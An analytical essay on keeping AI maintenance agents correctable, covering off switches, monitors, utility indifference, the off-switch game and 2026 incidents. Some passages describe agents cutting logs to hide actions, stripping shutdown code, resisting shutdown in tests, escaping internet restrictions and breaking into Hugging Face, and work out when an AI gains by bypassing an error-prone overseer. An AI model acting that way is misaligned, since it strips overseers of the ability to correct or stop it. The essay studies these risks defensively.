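Some bad changes will get through, so staged deployment starts with a few machines to limit how far they spread. Automatic rollback restores the old version when the error count passes a limit, even if neither the author nor the approver foresaw the fault.

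The CrowdStrike failure shows what happens when an update isn't released in stages. On 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a file of new rules for detecting attacks, which people had written. According to CrowdStrike's later analysis, one rule read a 21st value, but the program on each machine supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing value crashed both the program and Windows. Earlier tests hadn't exposed the mismatch because earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position. An automatic checker passed the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

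CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. This protected computers that hadn't received the file yet, but many of the others crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. To avoid this, a rollback mechanism has to run separately from the software that can break.

CrowdStrike sent these files out quickly because they respond to new methods of attack, and customers are exposed until they arrive. It handled updates to its main program more cautiously but sent the rules to everyone at once. If it had sent this file to 1% of those computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the rest would have received new protection an hour late. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages as well.

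Spending an hour on a staged rollout adds little risk when attackers need a day to turn a published fix into an attack. The delay is riskier when they are already breaking in, and an operator may then reasonably shorten the stages. Skipping them is hard to justify even then, since running the update for a few minutes on a few hundred computers would have revealed a fault like CrowdStrike's.

Faults that are rare or slow to appear can pass through every stage. If a change spoils one order in 1,000 and the first few pharmacies send 200 orders during the trial, the chance of seeing at least one bad order is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A fault that appears only at the end of the month will pass if the trial ends before then, as will code written to misbehave on a later date.

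A staged deployment also catches only the errors that show up in what the operator measures. In the insurer example, a monitor that counted rejected requests would show none, and the pipeline would install the patch everywhere. A monitor that compared the amounts requested with last week's would probably catch the error at the first few shops. Someone who knows the business has to choose that measurement. The agent also has to be prevented from editing the monitor, because it could remove the alarm while fixing the fault.

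## Correcting an AI that can change the software used to correct it

The pharmacy's agent might alter other tools besides the monitor. The first half of premise 4 covers all the software people use to watch, correct and stop an AI.

### Who has write access

Suppose the agent has performed badly for a week and the chain's engineers want to correct it. The monitor alerts them to a problem, and they check the logs to see what the agent did. They tighten its permissions, send it new instructions through the update channel and, if that doesn't help, use the off switch. All five tools are software and need maintenance for much the same reasons as the ordering service does.

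| Tool | Why it needs maintenance | What a bad change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The agent gets a new tool whose use nothing records | Leave out some of the agent's actions |
| Monitor | Order volumes grow, so the old alarm limits go off all day | Set limits that never go off |
| Permissions | Staff leave and new services open | Give the agent access to everything |
| Update channel | Its security certificate expires | Make the agent's machines reject all later updates |
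| Off switch | The agent moves to new machines | Stop only the machines it used to run on |

The off switch for a program in a data centre is often a command that stops certain processes on a list of machines. If the agent moves to another machine and nobody updates the list, the command will finish without an error and the agent will keep working.

At a small company, the agent may well be the one making these changes. The simplest way to let it repair the ordering service is to give it an administrator's account, but that also gives it access to everything else on the same machines. Taking away its right to edit the monitor's code doesn't fully protect the monitor, because the agent may still maintain a library that the monitor uses, the pipeline that builds the monitor, or the machine it runs on. The arrows that reveal self-modification also show whether the agent can change the off switch,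 which it can if any path of arrows leads from the agent to the switch.

### Accident, side effect and intent

Correction can fail by accident. For example, the agent replaces the faulty library wherever it occurs, the new version writes dates in a different order, and the monitor reports zero errors because it can no longer read the log. Correction can also fail as a side effect of a task. If somebody asks the agent to make the service faster, and writing logs takes up a tenth of the running time, the agent may cut the logging to a minimum. It would know how this affected the logs, but it would be doing it for speed. Finally, the agent could cut the logging in order to hide what it does next.

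The engineers would find a similar gap in the log in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Regularly feeding the monitor a planted error would expose the accident. A rule that the agent must never trade logging for speed would probably prevent the side effect, if the agent generally follows rules. Neither would do much against an agent that meant to hide something, since it could let the monitor report the planted error and suppress the rest. Denying the agent write access to the logging system works in all three cases.

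In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to stop them. Commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* disagree about whether this reflects a goal or just confusion about instructions.

### A space probe with a faulty receiver

An accident can end people's ability to correct a system as completely as a hostile act can. Suppose engineers can reach a space probe only by radio, and its software listens for messages and reprograms the probe when the right one arrives. As long as that software works, the engineers can repair almost anything, including their own mistakes. If they change the programming language the probe accepts to an awkward one, later repairs will be slow, but they can still switch back.

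Suppose a probe's operators update its receiver software, and a fault in the update makes the probe ignore every later message. They may have a correction ready within an hour, but they can't deliver it.

A timer could save the probe by restoring the old receiver software unless a message from Earth gets through within, say, three days. The faulty update would then delay the mission by three days instead of ending it. This works only if ordinary updates can't change the timer.

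The pharmacy's engineers are better off, because they can walk up to a machine or have the data centre wipe it. But if a company has sold its agent to 10,000 businesses and a bad patch breaks the update channel for all of them, staff may have to visit the machines one by one, as they did after the CrowdStrike failure.

### What corrigibility requires

The probe would have accepted any correction that reached it. An AI with goals of its own might receive a correction and work against it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term for an AI that doesn't. They require at least four things of such an AI:

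1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, people's attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells people about them.
4. It preserves people's ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The fourth condition covers everything the AI builds. If the pharmacy's agent writes a connector that runs by itself overnight, the off switch also has to stop the connector and any other agent that the first one starts.

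The third condition conflicts with the advice to deny the agent write access, since an agent can't repair an off switch it can't change. But the agent can still report the fault, which is all the milder version of the condition requires.

### Why an AI might resist

The usual reason to expect an AI to resist correction comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm unless their designers counteracted this. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It would also play less chess if someone changed its goal to checkers, so it has a reason to prevent that too. Neither reason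 depends on a survival instinct, and almost any other goal would give the robot similar reasons.

Omohundro also expected such an AI to treat barriers as problems to solve. If it couldn't edit its own code, it might build another agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of software on top of itself and edit that layer.

He allowed three exceptions to goal protection. An AI might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal. It might delete part of a very large goal to save storage space. Or it might adopt a desire for revenge and let its rivals know, to deter them.

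*AI prediction case study 5* objects that Omohundro cites people's desire for self-improvement as evidence, even though some people lack that desire and should count as evidence against him. It also questions his assumption that AIs will restate their goals as a utility function, which scores every possible outcome. He reasoned that inconsistent preferences are wasteful and that an AI that examined its own design would want to remove them. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up money and time.

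This argument is more convincing for an AI that redesigns itself than for one with fixed weights and a scaffold that people maintain, because the latter may remain inconsistent for as long as it runs. The argument is also about most possible goals, whereas developers try to train particular ones. It shows that intelligence alone won't make an AI willing to accept correction, but not that developers can't train that willingness.

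### Making an AI indifferent to the button

Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an AI accept shutdown. One part of the function scores the AI's ordinary work, and another scores how well it shuts down if somebody presses a button. If shutting down scores too low, the AI gains by keeping people from pressing the button, and if it scores too high, the AI gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by frightening them.

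A technique called utility indifference adds a correction to the shutdown score. For each action *a* that the AI could take beforehand, the correction is

f(*a*) = (expected work score if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown score if somebody does).

The AI then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't pay to influence the press. But it won't pay to keep the button working either. Suppose the agent can write a connector that ignores the button, or one that obeys it but takes slightly longer to write:

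| | Ignores the button | Obeys the button |
|---|---|---|
| Work score, button not pressed | 100 | 99 |
| Shutdown score, button pressed | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction | 1,100 | 99 |
| Total, button pressed | 100 | 99 |

The connector that ignores the button scores one point higher in both cases, and it would still do so if the shutdown score were −1,000,000, because the correction would cancel the larger loss too. Utility indifference therefore fails the fourth condition. An agent of this kind could accept shutdown today but no longer respond to the button after a year of maintenance, having removed the shutdown code from each part it rewrote because the code was slightly inconvenient.

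The technique can also, oddly, lead the AI to arrange for the button to be pressed, because it plans as if that will never happen. Suppose the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It values watching the toss at 5. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it counts only the heads case, so it values that plan at 10. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about causes might fix this, but they considered the failure to preserve the button harder to fix.

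They concluded in 2015 that nobody had solved even this small problem. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints later explanations from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that workshops with mathematicians produced no really good ideas. It also describes an AI that can edit its own code. The AI finds the lines that let people change its goals and, by default, deletes them.

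### Whether corrigibility maintains itself

In an essay also called *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more optimistic. He imagines an AI that does what its overseer would currently want. It turns off when she presses the button because she wants it to, with no need for carefully balanced scores. Christiano also suspects that goals that refer to the AI's own goals, which Omohundro treated as an oddity, will be typical of powerful AI.

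Christiano also argues that such an AI will tend to become more corrigible. An AI with slightly wrong values would normally build a successor that shares them, but an AI that is trying to follow its overseer's preferences knows she would want the successor to follow them better. This holds even if the first AI has misjudged some of those preferences. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a small misstep leads back to the path. If he is right, letting the pharmacy's agent maintain its own scaffold could improve oversight over time.

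One objection is that some errors prevent their own correction. Suppose an AI comes to believe that it must protect its operator's close friends. Years later, the operator falls out with them and tells the AI to obey her without exceptions. The AI might keep its exception for the friends and lie about it. A defender of Christiano's view can reply that an AI that lies about its code is no longer corrigible, and that people and the AI would be looking for such errors together. But they would have to find this error before it mattered, and the AI may develop it long after anyone last looked.

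An AI can also misunderstand how its own software works. One part may undermine correction without the rest of the system detecting it, and the AI may then make bad changes based on that misunderstanding. This is an ordinary maintenance problem that can occur even when the AI has good intentions.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* adds that training an AI to solve hard problems teaches it to get around obstacles, which can include people's attempts to correct it. It predicts that training will produce an imitation of corrigibility that breaks down as the AI becomes more capable. Christiano agrees in part, granting that corrigibility learned in training can fail in unfamiliar situations and doesn't protect against that kind of failure.

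His ravine analogy describes well what would happen to small errors that the AI can recognise and people can still correct. It doesn't cover the broken receiver, because even the most cooperative AI can't act on a correction that never arrives.

### The off-switch game

An AI might also leave its off switch alone because it expects people to use it well. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know. It has three options:

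- It can act at once without asking, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

The robot's goal is whatever is good for the person, who knows U. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the robot gains this much by waiting instead of choosing the better of its other options:

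Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the expected value, the average over everything the robot thinks possible. A perfect overseer allows exactly the actions that do good. With such an overseer, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

Suppose the action is installing a patch, worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2:

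- Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Deferring to a perfect overseer yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.
- Deferring to an overseer who errs with probability e yields 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

The last calculation follows *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which extends the game to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes. When e = 1/3, deferring and acting both yield 4. When e is higher, the robot estimates that it does more good by acting without asking.

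### When the overseer can't understand the patch

If an engineer can't understand a patch and guesses whether to approve it, she is wrong half the time. Deferring to her then yields 2, so even a well-intentioned AI would bypass her. In practice, people who don't understand a change tend to approve it. If she approves every patch, good or bad, deferring yields 4, and the AI neither gains nor loses by asking her.

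A slightly better overseer adds little to the value of deferring. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. The rate for patches may differ, but an engineer who caught 13.6% of bad patches would raise the value of deferring only from 4 to about 4.5. She would cancel that gain if she also rejected more than 6.8% of good patches.

Delay and the AI's confidence in its patch both lower the tolerable error rate. If waiting for approval loses 2 units of value because attackers are already breaking in, deferring is worse than acting without approval once e exceeds 1/6. If the AI is 99% sure that the patch is good, the limit is about 2%. The limit is the same when that confidence is misplaced, and a faulty AI may well be wrong about both its patch and its overseer.

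Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an AI should sometimes ignore a bad overseer. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. That seems right, but an AI that writes patches nobody else understands could decide that its engineers shouldn't be able to switch it off either. Making the AI less confident in its own judgment would give it more reason to defer, but would also make it less useful.

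The result also assumes that the robot is aiming at the person's good, which developers can't yet guarantee, and that the person's decision is its only source of information about U. If it had other sources, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it might disable the switch, learn more elsewhere and then decide. The game also has only one round, but much of the value of a working off switch is that people can use it later if the AI's estimates turn out to be wrong.

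The goals the robot considers possible must also include the correct one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the robot's incentive to obey shutdown. Soares and colleagues give a simpler example, an AI whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better and study the question carefully, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

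Developers shouldn't let an AI's acceptance of correction depend on how competent it thinks its overseer is. The AI would often rate its overseer's competence low on complex patches, perhaps correctly, but those patches are also the most likely to contain a hidden mistake.

### What actually runs

An engineer who understands a patch may still approve something different from what the machines run, because the engineer reads source code and the machines run the binary that a compiler makes from it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Ken Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler that secretly adds code to the programs it compiles. It adds the same code when it compiles a new copy of itself, so its own source code can be clean. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects anyone from untrusted code (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015).

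For the pharmacy, this makes approving source code a weak safeguard if the agent maintains the pipeline that turns it into binaries. The binaries can differ from the approved code even without malice. In one of the Bun regressions, the finished product left out a line that the developers' test version ran. Weights are a harder case because they have no readable version to approve.

Reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same binary, are a partial remedy. Cox (2023) explains in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* that anyone can then verify that a published binary contains no hidden changes by rebuilding it and comparing the two. But if every builder uses the same corrupted compiler, the copies will match despite containing the same hidden changes, so at least one check has to use a compiler with a separate origin.

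*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) observes that almost nobody makes even the simpler comparison between the binaries of open-source systems such as Linux and their source code. According to *It’s like flossing your teeth* (2023), much of the software industry believes reproducible builds are out of reach for most projects.

### Keeping the controls separate

The natural reply to premise 4 is that an AI can have write access to the ordering service but not to the controls. The chain could put the logs, the permissions and a basic monitor on separate machines, under accounts belonging to a few engineers. The agent could read the monitor's code and suggest changes, but only a person could install them.

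The logs need particular care because the agent's work has to add entries to them. Append-only storage can accept those entries without letting anyone change old ones. The software that carries out the agent's commands should write the entries, since an agent that writes its own could leave things out. Without these safeguards, the agent could defeat the monitor by altering the evidence the monitor relies on, as one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

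Signed builds protect the update channel. An engineer uses a secret key to digitally sign each approved binary, and the machines refuse any binary without a valid signature. A signature proves that the key's holder signed this exact file, but not that the file is good. Vagrant Cascadian, who works on reproducible builds, warns that a corrupted build system can deliver bad binaries with valid signatures, and that even a very secure build system is a single point of failure. Engineers could build each release on two unrelated systems that the agent doesn't maintain, and sign it only if the results match.

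An off switch can be outside the agent's reach if it doesn't depend on the agent's software. For example, the data centre can cut the power to the machines or disconnect them from the network, and the wholesalers can cancel the agent's passwords. But cutting the power stops only the machines people know about, so a copy of the agent elsewhere would keep running. To prevent this, the chain also has to control where the agent can start programs and rent computers. It should test the switch regularly, at times when stopping the agent does little harm.

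Separation works very well against accidents and side effects, because they involve no attempt to get around a locked account. It is less certain to work against an AI that intends to get around it. Omohundro expected a capable AI to work around barriers, and Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build an AI that wants to resist correction but can't. That is a good reason to seek corrigibility as well, but hardly a reason to give up separation. An agent would still have to find a flaw in the barriers before it could get around them, and its attempts might show up in logs that it can't edit.

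### What people lose by maintaining the controls themselves

Keeping the monitor separate from the agent takes labour, because people have to update the monitor as the agent changes the service. The agent makes 400 changes a day. Suppose 1% of them require an update to the monitor, and each update takes a person three hours to write and test. That makes 12 hours of work a day, which would occupy two engineers for most of their time. If they fall behind, the monitor will gradually stop recognising what the agent does, even though the agent has never modified it.

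The controls may also be less secure, because they contain libraries with flaws and people are slow to install fixes. An attacker who breaks into an unpatched monitor could turn it off as easily as a hostile agent could. Automatic updates from the makers of those libraries would help, as long as the agent doesn't deliver them. People too make mistakes in this kind of software, such as CrowdStrike's file.

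The chain could save much of the work by having two monitors. The agent would maintain a detailed one, with hundreds of checks that change along with the service, and people would maintain a crude one that counts orders, adds up payments and records which machines the agent uses. The crude monitor would rarely need changing, and it would still work if the agent broke the detailed one. It would miss subtle faults, so the chain would depend partly on the agent's honesty for those.

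Maintaining the crude monitor, the keys and the off switch by hand also gives a few engineers regular practice with the system they may one day have to correct. The operators Bainbridge described lacked such practice.

A second AI from another supplier could do some of this work instead. The first agent still couldn't edit its own controls, as long as it had no write access to the second one. But the second agent would need logs, permissions and an off switch too, and people would have to maintain those.

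## Stopping an AI that other systems depend on

Suppose the pharmacy chain has followed all of this advice. A few engineers maintain the off switch and test it every month, and the agent cannot change it. One morning the crude monitor shows the agent renting computers it has no obvious use for. The engineers could stop it within a minute. But the agent has done the chain's maintenance for three years, and nobody knows how the connectors to the chain's 30 insurers work, so the engineers decide to watch it for another week.

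The second half of premise 4 is about decisions like this one, where people are able to shut the AI down but can't accept the consequences.

### Three versions of the worry

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that even if people can eventually understand whatever a machine does, they may understand it too late to correct it. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall may not have time to react before the car hits it. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that they gave it the purpose they really want.

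Staged deployment slows the AI down, which eases the problem of speed that Wiener raised. But other systems' dependence on it remains a problem even when people have weeks to decide whether to stop the AI.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought that problem to a wide audience in a *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He quoted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which society hands more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off would be a kind of suicide. Joy learned only after reading the passage that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people with bombs. He condemned the crimes but thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

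In practice, different companies and governments would control thousands of off switches, although the passage treats society as having only one. A society might easily cope if any one of them were used, but not if all of them were used in the same week.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to heed what people want, even if no AI rebels. Each institution that relies on AI also puts pressure on the others to do the same. Applied to software maintenance, the argument implies that every company could keep a working off switch and still have a sound reason not to use it, since a company that shut down its AI alone would lose its customers to companies that kept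 theirs running.

That is a forecast about whole societies, and there is still little evidence for it. It is easier to examine the narrower claim that one operator may find it too expensive to stop one system.

### What a stop costs

In the off-switch game, switching the robot off has a value of zero. If other systems rely on the robot, switching it off has a negative value, and the size of the loss depends mainly on how quickly people can take over the robot's work.

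Suppose each day without maintenance costs the chain $1 million. The engineers have found signs that something is wrong with the agent, and if they let it run, there is a probability *p* that it will cause a loss of $500 million. Stopping it removes that risk but costs $1 million a day until people can do its work. If that takes *D* days, stopping pays when

*p* × 500 > *D*, or *p* > *D*/500.

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Stopping pays if *p* exceeds |
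|---|---|---|
| People take over in 2 days | $2 million | 0.4% |
| People take over in 60 days | $60 million | 12% |
| 60 days, and the daily cost rises by $100,000 each day | $237 million | 47% |
| 60 days, with a simple fallback that avoids 80% of the daily cost | $12 million | 2.4% |

The agent and the danger are the same in the first two rows, but an engineer who puts the chance of disaster at 5% should stop the agent in the first case and leave it running in the second. The third row is probably closer to real maintenance, because unrepaired faults pile up and interfere with one another. The fallback in the last row might be a phone line for prescriptions and a fixed script that renews certificates.

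The calculation so far assumes that the chain bears the whole loss. If $450 million of it fell on patients and insurers, the chain would lose only $50 million. With a two-day takeover, the chain would then stop the agent only if the risk of disaster were above 4%. With a 60-day takeover, stopping the agent would cost the chain more than $50 million, so it wouldn't do so even if the disaster were certain.

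Operators may also be tempted to put off the decision, because one more day of running adds little risk. If the risk of disaster is 0.1% a day, another day has an expected cost of $500,000, far less than the $60 million cost of stopping. An operator who makes only this comparison each day will never stop. But over a year, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%, for an expected cost of about $153 million. Meanwhile, *D* is likely to grow as the remaining engineers forget how the service works.

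The chain could pay for staff and practice runs to keep *D* small. Cutting the takeover from 60 days to 2 saves $58 million each time, so if the chain expects one such stop a decade, it could spend up to $5.8 million a year and still break even. It would have to spend that money every year, though, and most years would have no stop and therefore no savings.

The operator can also stop the agent for two days, inspect it and restart it, which is easier than replacing it. Maintenance suits this unusually well because a service can keep running for a while without its maintainer. The chain had three problems in its first month with the agent. If problems arrive at random at that rate, there is an 82% chance that none will arrive in any two days, but only about a 1 in 400 chance that none will arrive in 60 days. So a pause to investigate is usually manageable, and the difficulty comes if the investigation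 shows that the agent shouldn't be restarted.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Two episodes in 2026 give some idea of what happens when people do stop a capable AI.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day.

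Little seems to have stopped working apart from access to the two models. Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could go back to what they had used the week before. Anthropic published no estimate of anyone's losses. It presumably lost sales, and it had to train a new safety filter, which also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back* points out that subscribers got fewer free days with Fable 5 than Anthropic had first offered. The Glasswing partners went at least two weeks without their newest tool for finding flaws.

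This is weak evidence that stopping an AI causes little disruption, because the models were three days old and hardly anyone could have come to depend on them. Anthropic also didn't choose the stop, so the episode doesn't show whether a company would voluntarily accept such disruption. Operators might get very little notice of a stop. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Washington time, and took effect immediately, so anyone who relied on Fable 5 for maintenance would have had to find a replacement over the weekend.

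### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI did choose to pause training after an agent in one of its runs got past the company's internet restrictions on 20 September. The run continued for about two and a half hours after a person had begun reviewing the alert, so the staff, unlike Wiener's driver, had time to react. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports OpenAI's explanation that the run should have stopped automatically and that, when it didn't, there was confusion about whether somebody ought to stop it.

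OpenAI then extended the halt to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of those models with tools. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the end of the September pause to 1 October, although OpenAI didn't announce it until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, and its internal use of the models. So most of what stopped was OpenAI's own research, and the pause mainly disrupted OpenAI itself. The company also gave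 up training the model involved in the incident.

OpenAI has not given a figure for the cost of the pause. It said stricter security standards for its research had already brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had also halted some work in the summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A company under heavy competitive pressure stopped its best models twice in three months, largely at its own expense. This is evidence against the view that nobody will accept losses to stop a useful AI. But most of the paused work could wait. A training run can resume a month later, while an expired certificate causes trouble right away.

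OpenAI tested its repaired defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which OpenAI fixed before it ended the pause and restarted training. The company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If so, a pause that covers every capable model would also halt the work needed to end the pause. OpenAI could keep an older, better-understood model for this work, if it was good enough to find the holes that a newer one could use.

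### Withdrawing a model and stopping a maintainer

When a maker withdraws a model, customers can no longer use it, but what they have already made with it keeps working. For example, a program that Fable 5 wrote on 11 June still ran on 13 June. When an operator stops an agent that maintains live systems, those systems also keep running, but the repairs they need accumulate while the agent is off.

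The maintenance agent also has local knowledge that a new one would lack. Over three years, the pharmacy's agent has recorded which insurers reject orders on public holidays and why one connector sends every request twice. If the chain owns those notes and the scaffold, it can use them with a different model and lose fairly little. That would have worked in June, when the older Claude models were still available. It won't work if the fault is in the notes or the scaffold, or if every model that could do the job has the same fault.

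A takeover can be much slower than any one company expects if many businesses need one at the same time. A single chain could hire contractors, but if a supplier has to stop its agent at 10,000 businesses on the same day, they will all want the same contractors. Suppose each business needs two engineers for 30 days, and 1,000 engineers are available. The engineers can help 500 businesses at a time, so they need 20 rounds. The last business would get its maintenance back after 600 days, compared with the 30 days a company would measure if it tested its takeover alone.

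### Legal duties to keep a stop button

Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on making sure people can stop an AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them during use. This includes being able to override the system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control, so that it halts in a safe state. The rule is sensible for a machine that could hurt someone if it stopped halfway through a movement, but it leaves out most of the problem with stopping a maintenance agent. The agent can halt safely while the service it used to maintain becomes less safe each week.

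Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But someone can be competent to supervise an agent without being able to do its work. The operator of the healthcare platform, for example, could reject a bad scheduling page but couldn't have written a replacement herself. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust but doesn't require them.

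Many maintenance agents may be exempt from these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and that an AI agent isn't necessarily one. An agent is high-risk only if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that keeps a pharmacy's ordering software running probably doesn't qualify. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

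In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed a law specifically about shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is dated 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

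A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would require large AI developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a developer that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

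A penalty of that size would outweigh most commercial reasons for a developer to keep a model running. But while the pharmacy chain's supplier would obey the order, the chain would pay the $1 million a day. The developer would have to tell its users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to *consider* measures such as moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI, and the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Neither the Secretary nor the developer would have to make sure a backup exists or anyone knows how to run it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) noted that the bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses that use these models.

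The sponsors cite both the Hugging Face break-in and the suspension of Fable 5. The government had to "awkwardly use an export law" for the suspension, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would give the government a more suitable power for cases like that, but it fits the break-in less well. As Broadband Breakfast observes, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, and the break-in began during an OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

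So requiring organizations to be able to stop an AI doesn't ensure that they have the staff and skills to work without it. Europe's Digital Operational Resilience Act comes closer for the financial industry. Since January 2025, it has required banks and similar firms to have exit plans for outside computing services that support important functions. Firms must test these plans, which have to let them leave a supplier without disrupting their business. A hospital or pharmacy chain could do something similar by switching its AI agent off for a weekend, then for a week, and recording what breaks and how long people take to fix it.

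Even a tested exit plan may consist of switching to another supplier's agent. That protects the dependent systems if one model turns out to be dangerous. If all the models that could do the work share the danger, those systems still need people who can do it instead.

### Stopping an AI by neglect

AI systems depend on people too, and for far more than software:

| What an AI needs | What happens if people stop providing it |
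|---|---|
| Electricity | It stops at once, or when the backup generators run out of fuel |
| Cooling | Its machines overheat and shut down, usually within minutes or hours |
| Rented computers | It stops when the provider closes the unpaid account, after days or weeks |
| Software maintenance | It runs until something it relies on changes |
| Spare parts | It loses capacity over years as chips and disks wear out |

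An agent that maintained its own software perfectly would remove one row from this table. It would still need the power workers, the technicians who replace failed disks, and the factories that make new ones.

How quickly neglect stops an AI depends on what people stop providing. If 5% of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, more than half would still work after 13 years. Cutting off the electricity is much faster. If all that mattered was who could last longer without the other, people would win easily at present, because the pharmacy can usually run for days without its agent, while the agent would stop within an hour of losing power.

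However, people can hardly neglect the whole power grid, because it also supplies their homes and hospitals. They would have to cut off particular data centres, and whoever did that would face the same consequences as someone pressing the off switch. Neglect guarantees that people could stop an AI that resisted every software command, but it gives them no more reason to do so.

### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficiency

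The guarantee would disappear if AI systems became self-sufficient, meaning they could survive, reproduce and grow without people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers this plausible within 5 to 10 years. She proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence (AGI) because people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

In the Asterisk interview, she put the chance of self-sufficiency within 10 years at more than 50%. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, put the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20% chance it would never happen.

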